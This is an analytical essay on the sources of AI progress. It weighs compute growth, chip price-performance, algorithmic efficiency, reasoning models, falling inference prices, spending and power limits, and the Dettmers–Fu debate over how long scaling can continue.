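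Software that keeps a growing cluster busy raises a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but the larger number of chips accounts for all of the growth in the laboratory's computing speed since before the purchase.

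Spending also responds to prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling quickly but use is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. If chips stopped improving, laboratories might spend more to compensate, or less because each dollar bought less. The sixfold figure in the illustrative year leaves out both possible responses.

### What made training runs larger

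Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the separate estimate of 1.49-fold for chip price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute.

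The same growth came from more chips, better chips and longer runs. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which made these systems about 2.5 times as fast each year. Training compute grew twice as quickly.

| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
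| More chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| Faster chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| Longer runs and other changes | about 2× | 42% |

Faster chips account for a larger share here than in the calculation by cost because newer chips are also more expensive. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, and it has roughly 200 times the performance.

The last row is what remains after accounting for the chips, so it includes more than the length of the run. Developers may have used a larger part of each system, and some switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which the study's 16-bit speed measurements don't capture. Longer runs can't have produced a doubling every year for long, because a one-week run that doubled in length each year would take more than seven months after five years.

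Very long runs also become wasteful, because a laboratory that starts later can use better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date and can't change its equipment or methods along the way. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L produces an amount proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. With ninefold annual growth, g is about 2.2, so the best length is about five and a half months. The limit is not strict, because real runs can add chips partway through. But once runs are about this long, training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if laboratories add chips faster or the chips improve faster.

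### Dividing progress between computation and algorithms

When Epoch AI launched its first dashboard of trends, it said that algorithms and training compute had contributed "comparable amounts" to past progress. It later estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which implies a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. That is more than chips contribute and somewhat less than the growth in budgets.

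Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's rate, but they are weak support for it because they measure different things. Epoch AI's rate is for the computation needed for training. Amodei's guess of about fourfold probably combines several kinds of saving. *The Price of Progress*, another study by Gundlach and colleagues, found a rate of about threefold for the price of running finished models.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, core training methods have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The post, whose author has no experience of training language models, checks this estimate against a small example. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPUs for a week, for about $43,000. By early 2026, the open-source project nanochat could match GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73,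 using eight H100 GPUs for three hours. The post suggests a possible breakdown of this 600-fold saving.

| Possible source | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better training data | 8× | 33% |

Only the total was measured. The hardware factor comes from a trend of 30% a year, and the author chose the others as plausible values that multiply to 600. The example still shows how much the estimates depend on the test. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used educational text. Better text greatly improves scores on knowledge tests, but an experiment that compares two designs on the same text would not detect that gain.

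Algorithmic gains therefore plausibly range from about 1.3-fold a year for core training methods alone to about threefold when better data and scale effects are included. Across that range, algorithms have contributed anywhere from less than chips to almost three times as much, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The largest recent change, reinforcement learning, doesn't fit well into this accounting. A model attempts many tasks, software checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers have used this method to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The resulting models can solve problems that earlier models could not, so there is often no older method whose computing needs can be compared with theirs.

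Epoch AI has roughly estimated how much reasoning models sped up progress. The best score on its Capabilities Index, which rates models' general ability on a single scale, has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, a rate at which a 14-point gain would have taken 28 months. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because laboratories moved their best people and much of their computing to reasoning models.

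Reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, though Forethought found no conclusive evidence. A model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reinforce. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves a task once in 1,000 tries produces about one useful example, while a better starting model that succeeds once in ten produces about 100. Progress of this kind builds on the computation that made the starting model good, even though it looks algorithmic.

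Reasoning also moves computation from training to use. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 20 times as much arithmetic as a 500-token answer from the same model, and the model has to generate them one at a time. Faster memory and better networks matter more for this than a higher peak speed.

### Why a given score gets cheaper so quickly

The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than the price of computation. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A 49% annual gain in the price-performance of computation explains only 16% of that fall on a logarithmic scale, leaving an almost ninefold annual fall unexplained.

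In the best-known example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a fall of about 725-fold according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Earlier estimates also varied widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

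A simple formula shows where such savings can come from:

price of an answer = T × 2N × c × m / u

T is the number of tokens the model writes, N is the number of parameters it uses for each token, and c is the cost of one operation at the chip's peak speed. The provider uses a share u of that speed and charges m times its costs. Suppose that in one year T and N both halve, c falls by a factor of 1.49, u rises 1.5-fold, and m falls by a factor of 1.45. The price then falls 13-fold, although no single change is larger than twofold. These numbers are invented, since providers don't publish the real ones, but each corresponds to something that companies do:

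- **Smaller models.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. As the largest models improve, the small ones reach scores that used to require far more parameters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers this the main reason that running a model of a given quality gets cheaper.
- **Better training.** Better data and reinforcement learning can raise a small model's score, and can also teach it to reach an answer in fewer tokens.
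- **Serving software.** Providers can group requests more efficiently, store less for each token, or use speculative decoding.
- **Lower margins.** Competition can force a provider to charge less. This can't continue for long, because a company that cuts its price from five times its costs to 1.25 times has reduced it fourfold and has little left to cut.

*The Price of Progress* tried to isolate the technical part of the fall in prices by looking only at open models, where providers compete to run the same weights, and adjusting for cheaper hardware. That left the roughly threefold annual gain mentioned earlier. Together with better chips, this gain would explain about a 4.5-fold fall in price each year. The rest of the 13-fold fall could reflect shrinking margins, faster progress in closed models or the choice of benchmarks, but the published data can't separate them.

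Chips may also have contributed more than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index that rates hardware for inference by memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same chips supplied both, so each dollar's worth of hardware improved about 1.8 times as much for agents as for arithmetic. If arithmetic per dollar rose 49% in that year, capacity for agents per dollar rose about 2.6-fold, which would explain 38% of a 13-fold fall in price instead of 16%. The index is new and the figure covers only one year, but it fits the evidence that memory and communication limit text generation.

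### How long spending can replace better chips

AI laboratories are increasing their computing budgets quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At these rates, the two companies would together spend about $1.1 trillion a year within two years.

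Worldwide capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, according to an article from Epoch AI. That is nearly 1% of global output, according to a summary of the article by clawdbytes (2026). The largest cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and the price-performance of chips is rising 49% a year. Together, these should let the companies buy about 2.5 times as much new computing capacity each year as the year before. This matches the growth that Epoch AI finds in chip sales since 2024, after sales grew about sixfold in 2023.

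The next table shows the annual worldwide spending needed three years from now to keep capacity growing at two different rates. It starts from $1 trillion and assumes that buildings and power equipment get cheaper per unit of computing as fast as chips do.

| Annual growth in new capacity | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | $4.7 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 4× | $19 trillion | $64 trillion |

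If chips stopped improving, keeping up the present pace would require spending about 15% of today's global output after three years. More spending could therefore replace better chips for a year or two, but probably not much longer unless AI greatly increased economic output.

Individual laboratories can increase their computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing capacity still goes to uses other than frontier AI. But if frontier laboratories had a third of that capacity and their share grew fourfold a year in absolute terms while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in a little over two years.

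Increased power supply accounts for most of the growth in computing capacity at the largest data centres. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Those rates are 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing capacity per watt grew about 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, more power accounts for 70% of the growth and more computing capacity per watt for 30%.

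This pace will be hard to maintain. In November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be 6 million by then, though another site could still overtake Hyperion. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. SemiAnalysis considers the construction planned for 2027 largely secure, but says a long freeze on permits in Texas could delay projects due in 2028.

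Chip supply is growing too. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, and the computing capacity it shipped doubled because the newer chips are also faster. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Dettmers and Fu on the remaining gains

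Tim Dettmers argued in December 2025 that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He reasons that steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing resources, and that for years better GPUs supplied much of that growth, so costs rose slowly. He thinks GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as support for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Without better GPUs, he expects the cost of each further improvement to rise exponentially.

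The first part of the argument fits the data well. Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year while training compute has grown fivefold and its cost 3.5-fold. But the claim about GPUs is too strong. Shorter numbers alone can't explain the 3.7-fold gain from the A100 to the GB300, because Epoch AI's measure would show no gain for a chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Price-performance is still rising, though from the A100 to the GB300 it doubled only about every two and a half years.

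According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu replied that much of the existing hardware's capacity goes unused, with leading training runs at about 20% of peak speed. Meta's account of training Llama 4 Behemoth, quoted by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of training runs, supports this figure. Meta achieved 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs. Nesov identifies these as H100s, which have an 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, so Meta used about 20% of the peak. At that speed, the run's estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 46 days.

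Part of this unused capacity depends on which peak speed is used for comparison. The same run would have used 39% of the H100's 16-bit peak. In 2023 Epoch AI gave a typical range of 20% to 70% for training, so some runs may be able to go from 20% to 60%. That threefold gain would equal less than three years of chip improvement at 49% a year. Inference leaves more computing capacity idle, but much of it is idle because the chips are waiting for data from memory, which better software can only partly fix.

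Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because the models of 2025 were trained on older, smaller clusters. Events since then support him. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has about five times the capacity of the largest data centre of June 2025, and the best models have kept improving at about the same rate. *The End of GPU Scaling?* summarises his view that AI agents can already write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well software uses a chip. If he is right, AI is helping to recover the capacity he describes.

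Dettmers accepts that the models are useful, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. By August, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But in November, when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of its index, none met the standard it expects of employees.

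These results are evidence against a plateau in 2026, but they don't refute the claim that costs must eventually stop growing. Dettmers's later deadline is December 2027. Most of the data centres for 2027 are already secured, so the supply of computing power is unlikely to test his forecast before 2028.
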